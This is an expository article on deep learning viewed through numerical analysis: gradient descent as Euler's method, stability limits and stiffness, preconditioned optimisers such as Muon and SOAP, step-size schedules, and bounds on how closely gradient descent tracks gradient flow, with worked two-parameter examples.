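# Deep learning as numerical optimisation and as the integration of differential equations

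## Gradient descent, gradient flow and Euler's method

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, and training changes them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Most training methods are variants of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Each move has the same formula as a step of Euler's method, which Leonhard Euler published in 1768 to approximate solutions of differential equations. Each layer of a residual network, a common design, also has this form.

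Numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate answers to continuous problems, has a well-developed theory of how large the errors in Euler's method are, when they grow and how to reduce them. If gradient descent and Euler's method share more than notation, this theory should explain some of what happens when a network trains. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, calls the connection "more than an analogy" because gradient descent becomes unstable under the same condition as Euler's method.

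### Loss, gradient and curvature

Let w be the list of all the parameters of a network. In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, adds a vector of parameters and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The loss L(w) is a number that measures how badly the network fits the training examples, usually the average of the errors on each example. Training is the search for a w that makes L(w) small.

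The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone increases slightly. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves the opposite way:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ)

Here n counts the updates, and the learning rate η is a positive number that the person training the network chooses. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all the training examples. With millions of examples this takes a lot of computation, so most practical training averages the gradient over a random subset, called a mini-batch, drawn at each update. If every example has the same chance of selection, the mini-batch gradient equals the full-batch gradient on average, but any single update contains a random error. Below, "gradient descent" without a qualifier means the full-batch method.

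The gradient describes slope, and second derivatives describe curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. A function of one variable has one second derivative, while a function of many variables has a matrix of them, the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th slope changes as the j-th parameter grows. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and a small move along one of them changes the gradient only along that direction, in proportion to a number called the eigenvalue. A large positive eigenvalue means a steep-sided valley in that direction, a value near zero means almost flat ground, and a negative one means that the surface bends downwards. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, S.

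### Gradient descent as a solver

An ordinary differential equation gives the velocity of a moving point as a function of its position, dw/dt = f(w). A solution is a curve w(t) that has the prescribed velocity at every moment. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the standard guarantee that, as long as f does not change too abruptly, exactly one such curve leaves each starting point (though the curve may run off to infinity in finite time). Gradient flow is the equation in which the velocity is the negative gradient:

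dw/dt = −∇L(w)

The loss never rises along gradient flow. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the dot product of the gradient and the velocity, which equals −‖∇L(w)‖². *Learning by solving differential equations* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason to expect steadier training from methods that stay close to the flow. Gradient descent has a weaker guarantee, that a step lowers the loss if the gradient varies smoothly and the step is small enough (*From Optimization to Sampling Through Gradient Flows*, 2023).

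Few differential equations have a solution that anyone can write down as a formula. Euler's method approximates the solution by computing the velocity at the current point, moving in a straight line at that velocity for a time η, and then computing the velocity again:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + ηf(wₙ)

Replacing f with −∇L in Euler's method gives gradient descent. The learning rate η is the solver's step size, so n updates correspond to an elapsed time of nη, and halving η doubles the number of updates needed to cover the same stretch of the curve. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) works in the other direction, starting from the update rule and dividing the change in the parameters by η to get (wₙ₊₁ − wₙ)/η = −∇L(wₙ). As η approaches zero, the left side becomes a derivative and the equation becomes gradient flow.

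Up to this point nothing is approximate. The two formulas are the same formula. The approximation lies in the relation between the discrete points and the continuous curve, and the gap between them is the discretisation error. (*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) prefers the name "discretisation drift".)

### Local error, global error and order

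The local error is the error that one step introduces when it starts from a point exactly on the curve. A Taylor series gives its size. After a time η, gradient flow has moved from w to

w − η∇L(w) + ½η²H∇L(w) + smaller terms,

where H is the Hessian. The third term is there because the velocity itself changes along the way, at the rate H∇L(w). Gradient descent keeps the first two terms and drops the rest, so its local error is about ½η²H∇L(w). The error is therefore quadratic in the learning rate, and it is largest where the ground is steep along a strongly curved direction.

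The global error is the gap between the Euler iterate and the gradient flow at a fixed later time. Covering a time T takes T/η steps, and if each contributes an error proportional to η², the sum is proportional to η, so Euler's method has order one. In general, a method has order p if its local error is proportional to ηᵖ⁺¹. Runge–Kutta methods reach higher orders by evaluating the gradient at several points within each step.

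*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) relies on this first-order result to treat gradient flow as an accurate description of gradient descent at small learning rates. For a fixed time T, the error shrinks in proportion to η, but the result doesn't specify how large the constant of proportionality is. In the standard bound, that constant grows exponentially with T. The bound can be very loose, as an example in Mirzaei's lecture notes *Numerical Solution of ODEs* (2024) shows. For the equation dy/dt = −y, starting at y = 1 and running to t = 5 with a step of 0.2, the error bound is 14.7, while the actual error is 0.003. The bound has to cover the worst case, in which neighbouring solutions move apart and early errors grow, but solutions of this equation move together, so early errors shrink.

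### Stability and the two-curvature example

A small local error does not guarantee an accurate solution. In *A User's View of Solving Stiff Ordinary Differential Equations*, Shampine and Gear (1979) distinguish two requirements on the step size. Accuracy requires that each step introduce little new error, and stability requires that later steps do not amplify existing errors.

Mirzaei takes the equation dy/dt = λ(y − cos t) − sin t with y(0) = 1, whose solution is cos t whatever the value of λ. With a step of η = 0.001, Euler's method is off by about 0.00002 at t = 2 when λ = −10, but when λ = −2100 the computed value is of the order of 10⁷⁶. In the second case, each step multiplies any existing error by 1 + λη = −1.1, which amplifies the first tiny error about 10⁸² times over 2,000 steps. Reducing the step to 0.00095 changes the multiplier to −0.995, and the final error falls to 0.00000004.

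For a decaying quantity, λ is negative, and errors do not grow as long as the multiplier 1 + λη lies between −1 and 1, which means η ≤ 2/|λ|. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent acts on each eigenvector direction separately, with −λ equal to the eigenvalue. The most curved direction, whose eigenvalue is S, has the smallest limit, so the stability limit for gradient descent is 2/S.

An example with two parameters is small enough to work by hand:

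L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

The surface is a long, narrow valley, steep in the x direction and gentle in the y direction. The gradient is (100x, y). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so S = 100 and the stability limit is 0.02. One gradient descent update multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. Gradient flow over time η multiplies x by exp(−100η) and y by exp(−η).

| Learning rate | x, gradient descent | x, gradient flow | y, gradient descent | y, gradient flow |
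|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.010 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.150 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 0.979 | 0.979 |

At η = 0.021, just above the limit, x changes sign and grows by a tenth at every update. After 100 updates it is almost 14,000 times its original size. At η = 0.019 it changes sign and shrinks by a tenth at every update, so gradient descent converges. But a stable step can still be very inaccurate. Gradient descent jumps from one wall of the valley to the other, whereas gradient flow slides down one wall and multiplies x by about 0.15 in the time of one update. After ten updates, x is at 35% of its starting value under gradient descent and at about six billionths of it under the flow. In every row, y agrees with the flow to three decimal places.

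In the row for η = 0.010, gradient descent moves x exactly to the bottom of the valley in one update, whereas the flow only approaches it. This update is a poor integration step but a nearly ideal one for minimising the loss, because integration is judged by how closely it follows the flow and minimisation by how far it lowers the loss.

The loss of a real neural network is not quadratic, so its Hessian changes as the parameters move, and the limit 2/S changes with it. Makridakis notes that full-batch training typically operates right at this limit, in a regime known as the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) therefore uses plain gradient flow only until the sharpness reaches 2/η.

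### Stiffness

At η = 0.019, x needs 44 updates to fall to 1% of its starting size and y needs about 240. This is an example of stiffness, where the steep direction limits the step size and the run must then last long enough for the gentle direction to converge. According to the lecture notes *Numerical Methods for Stiff Ordinary Differential Equations*, the term goes back to work by Curtiss and Hirschfelder in 1952 on chemical reactions in which some components reach equilibrium almost at once while others barely change. The notes also give a two-variable system with decay rates of 1 and 200, which has the same structure as the valley above.

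Stiffness has no single agreed definition, but Shampine and Gear offer a practical test, which is whether stability, rather than accuracy, determines the step size. By that test, the valley is not stiff at first, because x is falling fast and following it closely would require small steps anyway. It becomes stiff once x is close to zero. Then only y is visibly moving, and a step of 0.1 would track it well, multiplying it by 0.9 where the flow multiplies it by 0.905. But the same step multiplies x by −9, so a residue of one billionth in x would exceed 3 after ten updates. Stability in the steep direction therefore still limits the step, even though x contributes almost nothing to the solution.

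A common measure of stiffness is the ratio of the fastest decay rate to the slowest, which is 100 here. Mirzaei warns against relying on it alone. A single equation can be stiff even though its ratio is 1, and one perfectly flat direction makes the ratio infinite even if no other direction causes trouble. Dherin and colleagues suggest that stiffness in network training can come from a loss surface that is smooth on a large scale but bumpy on a small one.

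### Residual layers

The second place where Euler's form appears is inside the network. An ordinary layer replaces its input with something new. A residual layer keeps its input and adds a correction:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + F(hₖ, wₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

Here hₖ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network has computed from one input after k layers, wₖ contains the parameters of the next layer, and K is the number of layers. The formula is one step of Euler's method, with step size 1, for a differential equation in which the hidden state changes and depth replaces time. In gradient descent, the parameters change instead, over the course of training. Gradient flow is also fully specified before anyone picks a learning rate, whereas the designer of a residual network specifies only the layers, which may or may not approximate a particular differential equation.

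### The four premises

The strongest version of the numerical view holds that deep learning is the integration of differential equations, and that this accounts for how trained networks behave. It needs four premises:

1. Each update, or each layer, is a step of a known scheme for a known equation.
2. The steps are small enough to follow that equation, or a corrected version of it.
3. Mini-batch noise and momentum (the use of past gradients in the current update) can enter the equation as further terms.
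4. The path settles what one wants to know about the trained network, including its performance on new data.

These claims can fail separately. For full-batch gradient descent, the first is true by algebra. In the valley at η = 0.019, the second fails for x if the equation is plain gradient flow, but both paths still end at the same point because the loss has a single minimum. On a loss with many minima, the same kind of inaccuracy could lead to a different network. A simple extra term may not describe the noise, even where the full-batch path is well understood. And an equation that predicted every parameter correctly would still not explain why the resulting network does well or badly on examples outside the training set.

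## What classical numerical optimisation says about training

Minimising a function and following a path are separate problems in numerical analysis, with different measures of error. In minimisation, the error after n updates is L(wₙ) − L*, where L* is the lowest value of the loss. This error doesn't depend on the route taken to wₙ. In path-following, the global error ‖wₙ − w(nη)‖ is the distance between wₙ and the point on the exact path at time nη, regardless of the loss at either point.

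Newton's method is good at minimising without following gradient flow at all. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian:

w′ = w − H⁻¹∇L(w)

In the valley L = ½(100x² + y²), multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ divides its first entry by 100. The Newton step is therefore (−x, −y), which reaches the minimum from any starting point. A Newton step is also an Euler step of size 1 for a different equation, dw/dt = −H⁻¹∇L(w), but it approximates that equation's solution poorly too. By time 1, the exact solution has covered only 63% of the distance to the minimum, while the Newton step has covered all of it.

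A method that follows the gradient flow accurately can be slow to reach the minimum. At η = 0.001, gradient descent stays close to the flow in the valley, but it needs about 4,600 updates to reduce y to 1% of its starting value, compared with about 240 at η = 0.019.

### The descent guarantee

For minimisation, the basic result is a bound on how much one update lowers the loss. Let w′ = w − η∇L(w), and suppose that the curvature does not exceed S anywhere on the segment from w to w′. On a quadratic, this S is simply the sharpness. On other losses, the sharpness at w may be too small a value, because the curvature can rise along the way. Taylor's theorem gives

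L(w′) = L(w) − η‖∇L(w)‖² + ½η²∇L(w)ᵀH̃∇L(w),

where H̃ is the Hessian at some point on the segment. The last term is at most ½η²S‖∇L(w)‖², so

L(w′) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηS/2)‖∇L(w)‖².

If the step size η is below 2/S and the gradient is not zero, the loss must fall. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/S, where it equals ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2S). The threshold 2/S is also the stability limit of Euler's method. Above it the loss may rise or fall, and full-batch training of neural networks runs near this limit much of the time.

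The guaranteed decrease per update gives a speed of convergence if the curvature is also at least m > 0 in every direction. Then ‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2m(L(w) − L*), so the gradient cannot be small where the loss is far above its minimum. Substituting this inequality into the guarantee at η = 1/S shows that each update multiplies the gap L(w) − L* by at most 1 − m/S. Reducing the gap to a fraction ε of its initial size therefore takes at most about κ ln(1/ε) updates, where κ = S/m is the condition number. The valley has κ = 100, the same ratio used earlier to measure its stiffness. The dependence on κ remains with mini-batches. In *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) derive a bound for noisy gradients in which κ multiplies the ratio of the noise to the smallest curvature.

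### Preconditioning as a change of geometry

The condition number depends on the units of the parameters. If we rescale x to u = 10x, the valley becomes ½(u² + y²), a round bowl with κ = 1, and gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the bottom in one update. In the original units, that update is the Newton step.

Preconditioning generalises this rescaling. The update is w′ = w − ηP∇L(w), where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. This is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent in the coordinates u = P^(−1/2)w, where the Hessian is P^(1/2)HP^(1/2). A good P makes the eigenvalues of this new Hessian nearly equal. Preconditioning changes the direction of steepest descent but not the points where the gradient is zero. It also changes the differential equation to dw/dt = −P∇L(w), so a result about the path of plain gradient flow may not hold for a preconditioned optimiser.

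Newton's method uses P = H⁻¹, which is impractical for large networks because the Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. The Newton step also goes uphill in any direction where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Practical optimisers use recent gradients to build preconditioners that need less memory and computation, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main ones are related. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, divides each entry of an averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Its P is diagonal, so it rescales the axes without rotating them.

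The newer methods use the fact that a layer's parameters form a matrix, whose gradient G is also a matrix. Shampoo keeps running averages A of GGᵀ and B of GᵀG, and moves along A^(−1/4)GB^(−1/4), which accounts for correlations between rows and between columns. SOAP rotates the gradient into the eigenvectors of A and B, applies Adam's rescaling there and rotates the result back. Muon takes a running average of the gradient, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with an approximation of UVᵀ, which gives every singular direction the same weight and doesn't require storing A or B. Shampoo also produces UVᵀ, for the current gradient, if A and B are computed from that gradient alone.

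In careful comparisons, these methods beat AdamW by a modest margin. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimisers separately on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as much training data as any other optimiser to reach the same loss. Compared with matrix methods such as Muon and SOAP, it needed on average about 1.3 times as much data for models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. Some earlier claims of a twofold gain relied on a badly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

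*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) tested Shampoo, which Wen and colleagues had not, and found a speedup of about 1.4 times for Shampoo, SOAP and Muon alike, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage did not decline with model size, provided that the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) followed the right scaling rules. Khona and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. With batches of up to 100 million tokens (word fragments), AdamW deteriorated while Muon and SOAP did not. Tuning may therefore partly explain why Wen and colleagues saw the advantage decline with size.

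Which optimiser does better can also depend on whether they are compared with equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on small models from identical starting points. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal time, Muon still led on images but AdamW led on language, because the standard Muon code spent over half the training time on the optimiser's own calculations. Better engineering can reduce this overhead, and Wen and colleagues cite figures below 10%.

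More accurate curvature information could still greatly reduce the number of updates. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) tested preconditioning with the full Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that leaves out the network's own second derivatives. On models of up to 150 million parameters, this took 5.4 times fewer updates than SOAP or Muon. The experiment tested what is possible, since the method requires too much computation for ordinary use.

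### Losses that are not convex

The bound with κ assumed positive curvature everywhere. A smooth loss is convex if its curvature is never negative, and the losses of deep networks are not convex. The descent guarantee itself survives, because its derivation used only an upper bound on the curvature. Adding it up over n updates with η = 1/S gives

‖∇L(w₀)‖² + … + ‖∇L(wₙ₋₁)‖² ≤ 2S(L(w₀) − L*).

The smallest gradient so far therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and reaching a gradient of size ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε² updates. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no deterministic gradient-based method can improve on this rate if all we know about the loss is a bound on its curvature.

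A small gradient is weak evidence that training has succeeded, because gradients are also small at poor minima, on plateaus and at saddle points, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) notes that a small gradient does not guarantee any kind of optimality for a general smooth function. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) showed that gradient descent almost always leaves saddles eventually but can take exponentially long, even from natural random starting points. With small random perturbations added, it reaches an approximate local minimum in polynomial time. This general theory does not explain why large networks reach very low training losses, so the explanation must involve some further property of those networks.

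### Steps that let the loss rise

Even for convex losses, a guarantee for one update is a poor guide to a whole run. At (1, 1) in the valley, the loss is 50.5. One update from there with η = 1, fifty times the stability limit, moves y to 0 and x to −99, and raises the loss to 490,050. A second update with η = 0.01 moves x to 0 and reaches the minimum. The best constant learning rate needs about 230 updates to shrink both coordinates to 1% of their starting values.

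The trick works because two updates multiply the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ), which is zero for both eigenvalues here. If the eigenvalues are unknown but lie in a given range, one can only keep the product small across the whole range. David Young solved this problem in 1953, as Altschuler and Parrilo (2026) recount in *Stepsize Hedging*. His steps are the inverses of the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial, and they reduce the number of updates from order κ to order √κ.

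Young's steps can diverge on convex losses that are not quadratic, and for decades nobody could prove that any schedule beat a constant step on such losses. Altschuler proved that one does in a 2018 thesis. If the curvature lies between 1 and 4, the best constant step is 0.4, which guarantees that the distance to the minimum falls by a factor of 2.78 every two updates. Alternating between steps of 1/3 and 1/2 guarantees a factor of 3.

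Altschuler and Parrilo call this idea hedging. Short steps do badly on nearly flat functions and long steps do badly on sharply curved ones, but a convex function's curvature cannot change freely enough between steps to make both do badly. Their "silver" schedule extends hedging to any number of updates. In units of 1/S, it begins √2, 2, √2, 2 + √2, and the 32nd step is about 35, far beyond the stability limit of 2. The number of updates needed grows as κ^0.786. For κ = 10,000, ignoring constants, the schedule needs about 1,400 updates, compared with 10,000 for a constant step and 100 for Nesterov's method, which adds momentum.

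If the curvature has no positive lower bound, the gap shrinks as n^(−1.27) with the silver schedule and as n^(−1) with constant steps. Ye and Liu (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, proved that no other schedule of non-negative steps fixed in advance has a better exponent. Gradient descent with such a schedule therefore cannot match the n^(−2) rate of momentum.

For some losses a constant learning rate is enough. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) studied logistic regression, which fits a linear classifier, on data that some linear rule classifies perfectly. With a budget of T updates and a learning rate η proportional to T, the loss oscillates at first, then falls steadily to about 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. The curvature of the logistic loss shrinks along with the loss, so once the loss falls below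 1/η, it never rises again. The paper also gives a two-example dataset on which, if the learning rate is constant and the loss never rises, the loss after T updates is still at least of order 1/T.

The oscillation is a side effect of the long steps and is not needed for fast convergence. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) increases the step size on a preset schedule for the same problem, and obtains nearly exponential convergence without the loss ever rising.

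The result does not hold if no linear rule classifies the data perfectly. In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024) found datasets on which gradient descent settles into a permanent cycle, even at a learning rate below 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness at the minimum. Gradient descent at such a rate is stable near the minimum, but the loss surface can be more sharply curved elsewhere.

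Wu, Bartlett and colleagues extend their theorem only to two-layer networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. For deep networks, these results show that a rising loss is compatible with fast minimisation, but they don't prove that it helps.

### Why a better minimiser need not give a better model

Training minimises the loss on a sample of examples, whereas the goal is a low error on new ones. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the gap between a trained model's expected error and the lowest possible error into three parts:

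- Approximation error is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best one that the chosen family of models contains.
- Estimation error is the extra error from minimising the loss on a finite sample instead of on the whole population.
- Optimisation error is the change in expected error from stopping before the exact minimum of the training loss.

A better optimisation algorithm affects only the third part, the optimisation error, so it gains almost nothing when the first two dominate. The optimisation error can even be negative, because it compares errors on new data, and a model that stops short of the exact minimum may do better on that data than one that reaches it.

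Computing time adds another reason. In the convex problems that Bottou and Bousquet analyse, full-batch gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ρ) updates to bring the training loss within ρ of its minimum. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per update, needs on the order of κ²/ρ, which is far more when ρ is small. But with a billion training examples, one full-batch update takes as much computation as a billion stochastic ones. When computing time is limited, stochastic gradient descent can therefore process more data and reach a lower expected error. In an interview published by Facebook (2018), Bottou said that the method had worked even better than this framework predicted, because of helpful effects that the analysis had left out.

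Experiments on neural networks also show that loss is an imperfect measure of a model's usefulness. In Wen and colleagues' largest comparison, Muon reached a given loss slightly faster than AdamW, but the resulting models had nearly the same average score on ten language benchmarks (66.98% for Muon and 67.15% for AdamW). *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that the ScheduleFree optimiser reached losses similar to those of other optimisers, but that the models it trained produced samples of different quality.

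The three-part split is less informative for large networks than for the models it was designed for. Classically, a larger family of models lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error, but *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that neural networks can reduce both errors at once. Bottou and Bousquet also assume that the training loss has a single minimiser. A large network can have many minimisers with the same training loss but different errors on new data, so its estimation error depends on which one the optimiser reaches.

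## How closely gradient descent follows gradient flow

Gradient descent and gradient flow can start from the same parameters and end at different minimisers. A result about where the flow goes therefore applies to a trained network only if gradient descent follows the flow closely enough, and "follows" can mean three things:

- Gradient descent is close in parameters if the global error ‖wₙ − w(nη)‖ stays small.
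- It is close in loss if L(wₙ) stays near L(w(nη)), which can happen even when the two points are far apart.
- It ends at an equivalent solution if both runs finish with networks that compute nearly the same function, whatever happened on the way.

If the loss has bounded gradient and curvature, gradient descent and gradient flow have similar losses when their parameters are close. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026), the gradient is at most 1 and the curvature at most S. Up to time T, the parameters of the two therefore differ by at most d = ½SηT, and their losses by at most d + ½Sd².

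Gradient descent and gradient flow can reach equivalent solutions without staying close in either sense during training. In the valley at η = 0.019, the two paths differ widely in x but reach the same minimum. Even the final parameters can be far apart, because reordering the units within a layer changes the parameters but not the function. Conversely, two paths can stay close along a ridge for most of training and then descend into different valleys.

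### Errors on a saddle

The loss L(x, y) = ½(x² − y²) curves up in the x direction and down in the y direction, with curvatures 1 and −1. Over a time t, gradient flow multiplies x by exp(−t) and y by exp(t). Gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1 at each update. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.01, the two compare as follows:

| Time | x, gradient flow | x, gradient descent | y, gradient flow | y, gradient descent |
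|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.201 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 1.484 | 1.174 |

The gap in x peaks at about 0.02 and then shrinks, because both values approach zero. The gap in y grows from 0.001 at time 1 to 0.31 at time 5, and by time 10 gradient flow has reached y = 220 and gradient descent y = 138. Errors shrink where the surface curves up, because neighbouring points move towards each other, and grow where it curves down, because neighbouring points move apart. A learning rate of 0.01 cuts the gap in y at time 5 to 0.036, but takes ten times as many updates.

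Part of this gap is only a delay, since gradient descent reaches the flow's final height of 1.48 between its 52nd and 53rd updates instead of at the 50th. Changing the starting point slightly also removes most of the gap. If gradient descent starts from y = 0.01264, it meets the flow at time 5 and stays within 0.027 of it until then.

Orvieto and Lucchi (2019), in *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms*, proved that such a starting point exists for any quadratic saddle with no flat directions if the learning rate is small enough. This guarantee is weaker than closeness from a shared start, because the run of gradient descent that stays near the flow's path may not be the one actually carried out.

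### The error bound

Elkabetz and Cohen apply a general theorem from numerical analysis to losses of any shape. They begin with the initial value problem of finding the gradient flow curve w(t) that starts at w₀. They then join the gradient descent iterates with straight lines to form a second curve, whose velocity changes only at the updates. Let e(t) be the distance between the two curves.

This distance changes for two reasons. One is that gradient descent uses an old gradient between updates. If γ is the largest gradient near the path, the second curve moves at most γη before the next update. If β is the largest curvature in absolute value, the gradient changes by at most βγη over that distance. The other reason is that the two curves are at different places, where the gradients differ. Let m(t) be minus the smallest Hessian eigenvalue near w(t), so that m is positive where the surface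 curves down in some direction. This second effect changes the distance at a rate of at most m(t)e(t). Together they give

e′(t) ≤ m(t)e(t) + βγη.

If both curves start at the same point, solving this inequality gives

e(t) ≤ βγη ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ m(r) dr) ds.

The exponential is the largest factor by which an error made at time s can have grown by time t. When m is constant, the integral has a simple form:

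| Curvature near the path | Bound on the distance at time t |
|---|---|
| At least \|m\| > 0 in every direction (m < 0) | βγη/\|m\| |
| Never negative (m = 0) | βγηt |
| As low as −m in some direction (m > 0) | βγη(exp(mt) − 1)/m |

The constants β, γ and m only have to hold within a distance ε of the flow's path. Suppose the learning rate is small enough to keep the bound below ε until time T. If gradient descent moved farther than ε from the path before time T, there would be a first moment at which e(t) = ε. The bound would still apply at that moment, because gradient descent had stayed within ε of the path until then, so e(t) would be below ε, which is a contradiction.

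The exponent in Elkabetz and Cohen's bound contains only the smallest eigenvalue. The more common textbook bound, which *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) quotes, has the largest eigenvalue, S, in the exponent, so it grows like exp(St) even for least squares, which is convex. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, exp(St) is about 10⁴³ at time 1, whereas Elkabetz and Cohen's bound does not grow with time.

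The bound can still be loose. For the x direction of the saddle, it gives roughly 0.1, while Orvieto and Lucchi's sharper formula for strongly convex losses gives 0.05 and the true maximum is 0.02. For some convex losses, the gap stays finite even though the curvature has no positive lower limit. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (2026) proves this for the gap between gradient descent and a reference flow in logistic regression on separable data. Once the loss is small, the gradient shrinks so fast that all later errors add up to a finite total.

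When the curvature is negative, the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow can actually grow exponentially. Elkabetz and Cohen construct a loss on which the flow first crosses a region with curvature −a in one direction and −a/2 in another, where discretisation makes gradient descent deviate slightly from the flow. The flow then enters a region where the curvature is −a in both directions, and the deviation grows like exp(at). Unless the step size η is at most a constant times ε·exp(−aT), no iterate comes within ε of the flow's position at time T, so the gap is not just a matter of gradient descent reaching the same point later.

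### Curvature along the path of a deep network

How closely gradient descent follows gradient flow in deep learning therefore depends on how negative the curvature gets along the path. Elkabetz and Cohen study networks with homogeneous activations, meaning that the fixed function σ applied in each layer satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c ≥ 0. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has this property, and so does the identity function, which makes the network linear. With three or more layers, and under mild conditions on the data, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue has no lower limit across the parameter space, so a bound based on the most negative curvature anywhere in that space is useless.

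A network with three layers of one parameter each shows why the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue can be much less negative along the gradient flow path than elsewhere. Let the loss be ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². At the point (0, 0, c) with c > 0, the smallest eigenvalue is −c, which can be arbitrarily negative. But along gradient flow, w₁², w₂² and w₃² all change at the same rate, so the differences between them stay constant. If all three parameters start small, one cannot become large while the others stay near zero.

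Suppose that all three equal u. Until u reaches 0.74, the smallest eigenvalue is 5u⁴ − 2u, which starts near zero, falls to −0.70 at u = 0.46 and rises back to zero. It is never negative after that. If the run starts at u = 0.1, a small error can grow by a factor of at most about 33 while the eigenvalue is negative, however long training continues.

Elkabetz and Cohen prove a general version. Let W be the product of all the weight matrices of a linear network with K layers, and let φ(W) be the loss as a function of that product. If the flow starts near zero, the smallest eigenvalue along it is at least

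−(K − 1)·√d·‖∇φ(W)‖·‖W‖^(1−2/K),

minus a term that vanishes as the starting parameters shrink. Here d is the smaller of the input and output dimensions. For three or more layers, ‖W‖ makes the expression small at the start of training, and ∇φ(W) makes it small near a global minimum. The authors call such a path "roughly convex".

A similar bound holds for ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. The bound approaches zero if training reaches a perfect fit and at least one layer does not become large. However, the loss of a ReLU network has kinks, and the theorem applies only in the smooth regions between them, so the argument for these networks is incomplete.

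### From a convergent flow to convergent gradient descent

Elkabetz and Cohen complete the argument for linear networks with one output and squared error, trained on inputs transformed to be uncorrelated with unit variance. They first show that the flow comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest loss by a known time. They then use the curvature result to limit how much errors can grow up to that time, and the error bound to find a learning rate that keeps gradient descent close to the flow. Nearby parameters give similar losses, so gradient descent also nearly reaches the global minimum.

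This works with probability one from a suitable random start near zero. According to the authors, it was the first such guarantee for a network with three or more layers whose size does not depend on the data.

Elkabetz and Cohen's theorem requires a very small learning rate. Their formula permits a rate of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ for three layers, a favourable starting direction, the largest starting point that the theorem allows and a tolerance of 0.01. The number of updates also grows exponentially with depth. Ohad Shamir proved in 2019 that this growth is unavoidable for linear networks with a single unit in each layer, but it is an open question whether it is unavoidable in Elkabetz and Cohen's setting.

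### Measured gaps

In practice, gradient descent also stays close to the flow at much larger learning rates. Elkabetz and Cohen trained small networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The fully connected networks, either linear or ReLU, had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and 10 outputs. They ran full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point with η = 0.001 and with learning rates 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, then compared the runs at equal elapsed times.

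The loss curves barely changed, and the distances between runs were small compared with the distance each had moved from its starting point. Two convolutional networks gave similar results. The reference was gradient descent with smaller steps instead of the flow itself. This is a reasonable substitute because, if the error is proportional to η, a run with a learning rate 20 times smaller has a twentieth of the error.

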